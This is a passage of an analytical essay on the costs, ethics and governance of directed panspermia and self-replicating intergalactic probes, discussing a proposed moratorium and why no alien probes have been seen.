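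That figure omits the sails, which weigh about ten times as much as the capsules and raise the cost to about $120. The table adds the cost of sails to Mautner's estimates for several targets. It compares each total with average wealth of $69,000 and uses a Pareto distribution with α = 1.3 to estimate how many people could afford it.

| Target | Mass to launch | Launch cost | Multiple of average wealth | People able to pay (K) |
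|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fomalhaut, 23 light years away | 12 grams | $120 | 0.002 | Most adults |
| One young planetary system, 520 light years away | 2.4 tonnes | $24 million | 350 | About 600,000 |
| One clump of gas collapsing into a star | 1,200 tonnes | $12 billion | 175,000 | About 190 |
| A whole star-forming region | 120 million tonnes | $1,200 trillion | 17.5 billion | Nobody |

The last project would cost more than twice the value of everything people own, and Mautner thinks it would need materials from space. The others would cost far less, though these figures cover only the launch. Somebody would also have to breed hardy microbes, manufacture millions of tiny sails and get them clear of the Earth. But even if the Fomalhaut mission cost ten thousand times as much as its launch, or $1.2 million, tens of millions of people would own enough to pay for it.

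Other methods might not need sails. *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia*, on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, describes work by Christopher McKay, Paul Davies and Simon Worden on using interstellar comets to carry microbes. Someone using this method would only have to reach a comet as it passed through the solar system.

Getting access to a rocket may be harder than paying for one. Few organisations own rockets, and they could refuse to carry the microbes if they knew about them. But a few grams would be easy to hide in a larger spacecraft.

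Some people are certainly willing to spread organic life through the Milky Way and beyond. Centauri Dreams' *Directed Panspermia* (2010) describes one group that wants to, the Society for Life in Space. Its members can't hope to profit from this. As *SETI in vivo* (2017) points out, the only motive for seeding is that people value life.

### Whether seeding would be good

Biocentrists value life in itself, so they consider a universe with more life better than a lifeless one. Seeding other planets would also let life continue if a catastrophe destroyed it on Earth. *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022) develops this case. The Earth can support life for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, but some small stars will shine for trillions. Life may be rare, and humans are the only species on Earth that could spread it. If humans die out before doing so, another species is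 unlikely to replace them.

Sivula asks readers to imagine the last person alive, who knows that all life will die out painlessly after her. She could save fragments of it with some effort, but decides not to. He expects most people to think her choice is wrong even though it harms no human, which suggests that they value life for its own sake.

Seeding looks much worse to welfarists, who care about how living things feel. Sandberg points out that microbes would probably evolve over billions of years into animals that can feel pain and fear. Natural selection works through predation, starvation and parasites, so seeding might turn a lifeless planet into what he calls a "suffering machine".

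The number of animals that die young makes this worry more serious. Sivula notes that a trout lays between 200 and 6,000 eggs in a season, and only a few survive to adulthood. If many of the others live long enough to feel pain, most lives in the species may contain more suffering than happiness. But nobody knows when a young fish begins to feel, how to weigh its suffering against an adult's pleasures, or whether life elsewhere would evolve similarly.

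Sivula also considers the harm seeding could do to life already on the target planet. He thinks better technology could reduce this risk, for example by helping people find planets that are habitable but lifeless. He sees no comparable solution to the problem of suffering, and concludes that humanity should abstain for now.

Sharing evidence might not settle this dispute, since a biocentrist and a welfarist could agree on every fact about a seeded planet but disagree about whether to create one. Whoever most wanted to seed the planet would be a free driver, as in solar geoengineering.

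### The proposed moratorium

In *To seed or not to seed*, Soryl and Sandberg (2025) propose a temporary moratorium on directed panspermia, at least until people can predict its long-term outcomes. They lean toward opposite sides of the moral debate but agree on waiting. They cite factual and moral uncertainty, the possibility that nobody could undo a launch, and the lack of global coordination over space technology. Centauri Dreams quotes them as wanting to prevent any launch without widespread agreement among people interested in the long-term future of space.

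A slow launch might leave people more time to reconsider than this suggests. If someone sent microbes to Fomalhaut on Mautner's sails, a ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light could leave 40,000 years later and still arrive first. The people who sent the ship could then try to keep the planet sterile, but they would need to know about the launch and care enough to respond, and it would be risky to rely on that so far in the future.

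Waiting also puts galaxies out of reach, because the universe is expanding. Soryl and Sandberg estimate the loss at three galaxies a year, with about a billion potentially habitable planets. But the fastest probes considered in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) could reach about four billion galaxies, so a thousand-year moratorium would lose less than a millionth of them. A project limited to the Milky Way would lose nothing in this way, because the expansion doesn't carry the galaxy's own stars away.

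A more serious drawback of waiting is that humanity may not survive that long. Sivula cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance that humanity won't survive the next century. If that is right, waiting a century carries roughly a one-in-six chance of losing the opportunity permanently. Losing it would matter a great deal to a biocentrist, but a welfarist who expects mostly suffering would not see it as a loss.

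The moratorium could be difficult to enforce. According to the review on Centauri Dreams, worry about suffering in the remote future is unlikely to stop anyone seriously attempting to seed a planet. Suppose the 600,000 people able to spend $24 million could all obtain a launch. To keep the chance of a seeding launch below 1% over a century, each person's chance of choosing to launch in a given year would have to average less than one in six billion. An appeal to conscience would be least likely to persuade the most committed biocentrists, so a moratorium would probably have to control rockets and their cargo. Sivula notes that the Outer Space Treaty already calls for avoiding harmful contamination of space and other worlds.

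### Reaching other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate what it would take to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy. Automated machines would first take Mercury apart and use it to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. Early collectors would power the mining that supplied later ones, so the work would speed up. Starting from one square kilometre of solar panels, the work would take about 31 years.

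The swarm would then power electromagnetic guns or similar launchers. In the main design, each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself from an asteroid, and a much heavier rocket for slowing down. The table shows how long the swarm would have to run to launch all the probes if one third of the Sun's output became usable energy. The last column gives the time for a 500-tonne replicator, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as an upper limit.

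| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, compared with light | Galaxies within reach | Time, 30-gram replicator | Time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The price of a single probe matters more for a unilateral launch, because a replicator that reached another galaxy could build more probes there. Launching one fusion probe takes about 1.8 × 10^21 joules, including losses in the gun. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity would cost $50 trillion, or about 720 million times average wealth.

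A star-powered civilisation could launch the probe far more easily. If ten billion people shared the swarm's energy equally, one person's share would provide enough energy for the probe in 39 hours. With a million times as many people, that would take about 4,500 years.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. At 99% of the speed of light, a tiny grain of dust could destroy a probe, so they plan for 40 probes per galaxy. The number needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust. By their formula, ten times as much dust would mean sending hundreds of trillions of probes to each of the farthest galaxies. Nobody has built anything like the 30-gram replicator, and using the 500-tonne one instead would make the project millions of times more expensive.

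Unlike a microbial mission, a colonising probe might make money. It could build solar collectors around another star, use the energy for research or computing, and send the results home. In a year, a swarm of collectors like the Sun's would collect about two trillion times the energy needed to launch the fusion probe. If the results were worth as much as that energy, an investor who required a 7% annual return could wait about 420 years for them and still earn it.

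But investors would have to trust that, for centuries, the probe would keep working for them and nobody would seize their profits. If a colony traded with everyone on equal terms, other people would benefit as much as those who had paid for it, so few would volunteer to pay. Profit is therefore most likely to motivate launches by large governments, or by patient investors in a very stable civilisation.

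### Wealth that keeps growing

If wealth per person grows 2% a year and the price of a launch never changes, the cost relative to average wealth halves every 35 years. After about 1,030 years, the average person could afford the $50 trillion probe, and if growth continued, almost everyone eventually could. Cost would then no longer prevent a launch, so only lasting restraint or control could keep the probability of one low.

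Armstrong and Sandberg make a similar argument about energy. As a civilisation's energy supply grows, groups within it come closer to being able to launch probes on their own. The groups they mention include utilitarians who want to spread value across the universe, space enthusiasts, some religious groups, and people trying to escape a dominant power.

Growth can't make relative cost fall forever. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much. If energy use grew 2% a year, it would reach the Sun's output in about 1,500 years. People might keep getting richer by using energy better, but a project that needed a fixed amount of energy would stop getting cheaper relative to average wealth.

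That limit would give little protection against a single probe if ten billion people shared the swarm's energy. Launching probes to every galaxy would still use almost seven million years of one person's share, so nobody with an average share could do it alone.

AI could also push the price down. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a preprint from June, Ivliev (2026) argues that the cost of each extra probe could fall dramatically once machines handle design, manufacturing, launch and repair. He considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy would be about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $1.25 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

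Energy is only part of the cost. Ivliev doesn't estimate the price of building an autonomous space industry, and that price could remain enormous even if each extra probe were cheap. The first launch might then need a government or a giant company, while later ones might need only access to existing factories. Whoever owned the factories could keep prices high or refuse to sell.

Willingness must fall to offset the growing number of people able to launch. If ten billion people were able to, and each had a yearly chance q of one in a trillion of doing so, the chance of a launch would be about 1% a year and 63% over a century. A norm that bound everyone could prevent this, but it would have to last for thousands of years.

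Even if a launch is certain given unlimited time, the risk may be unimportant over any period that matters. If the chance of a launch were 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, a launch would eventually be certain. But the cumulative chance would take about 10^30 years to reach 50%, far longer than any star will shine.

Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group could control launches by sending "police probes" across most of the reachable universe before anyone escaped. The probes could remain unobtrusive and stop unauthorised changes. To prevent unilateral launches this way, one group would have to carry out an even larger launch and trust its machines for billions of years.

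The same fear could start a race between civilisations that would all prefer to leave the universe alone. Each might worry that another would take distant galaxies and use them against it. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that none has a good reason to hold back, since launching first is cheap and always reduces the risk. Their conclusion leaves out the danger that the police probes would malfunction or have bad instructions. A civilisation that took this danger seriously might wait, especially if it had seen no sign of a rival.

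### Why we see no alien probes

If other civilisations faced the same falling costs, some of them might already have launched probes that reached us. Suppose M civilisations have had time to do so, and each independently has a chance P of launching. The chance that none launches is

(1 − P)^M

With ten civilisations and a P of 50%, the chance that none launches a probe is about 0.1%. Seeing no probes is therefore evidence against many civilisations with a high P, but it is consistent with a small M, a low P, or probes we haven't noticed. If we would notice each launch with probability d, the chance of seeing none is (1 − Pd)^M.

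M could be large if civilisations are common. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had left two billion years ago. The next table gives the highest P that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing nothing. The last row assumes one civilisation in each of those galaxies.

| Civilisations (M) | Highest P if we would notice every launch | Highest P if we would notice 1% of launches |
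|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | No limit |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30% |
| 2.6 million | About one in 860,000 | About one in 8,600 |

We can learn little about P from these limits unless we know M, which could be zero. M could be small because life or intelligence rarely begins, which would explain the silence. Alternatively, civilisations might destroy themselves before they can send probes, which would make P low. Sotos proposed biotechnology as a cause of this, so P may depend on whether a project like the alga becomes affordable before space travel does. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that self-destruction explains the silence, because it would have to happen almost every time. They think civilisations could launch the probes as little as a few decades after acquiring dangerous technologies.

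P could also be low because civilisations choose not to expand. Ivliev discusses Sergey Popov's proposal that civilisations will eventually leave major decisions to AI, which may reject galactic expansion as a prestige project. If similar reasoning persuaded all civilisations, their decisions would not be independent, and even a large M would be compatible with silence. Ivliev replies that what is rational depends on one's goals. A civilisation that wanted to preserve its knowledge could send small archives without building an empire, and only one old civilisation would have to do so.

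He expresses this as the condition pV > c, where p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that one distant backup could survive, V is the value of what would be lost, and c is the cost of sending backups. This formula applies if the backups are certain to work. If they have only a chance s of saving anything, the condition becomes psV > c. Very cheap probes could still meet it, but a civilisation that doubted its archives would ever be useful might reasonably decide not to send them.

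Ivliev thinks the simplest explanation for the silence is that no old civilisation with an autonomous space industry arose close enough to reach us. That explanation doesn't require every civilisation to hide or show restraint. But he expects successful probes to be small and quiet, and searches for such objects in the solar system have hardly begun. Astronomers have found no galaxy that clearly gives off the waste heat of a civilisation using most of its starlight, but a few inactive machines on an asteroid could easily have escaped notice.

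Our own existence may also bias the evidence. If expanding civilisations take over the planets they reach, people could only have evolved on a planet none of them had yet reached. We would then see no probes here even if launches were common elsewhere.

Launches of microbes would be even harder to detect. *SETI in vivo* considers the possibility that an early civilisation seeded other planets and that life on Earth descends from one of those missions. If so, a launch did happen, but searching the solar system for machines would never reveal it.
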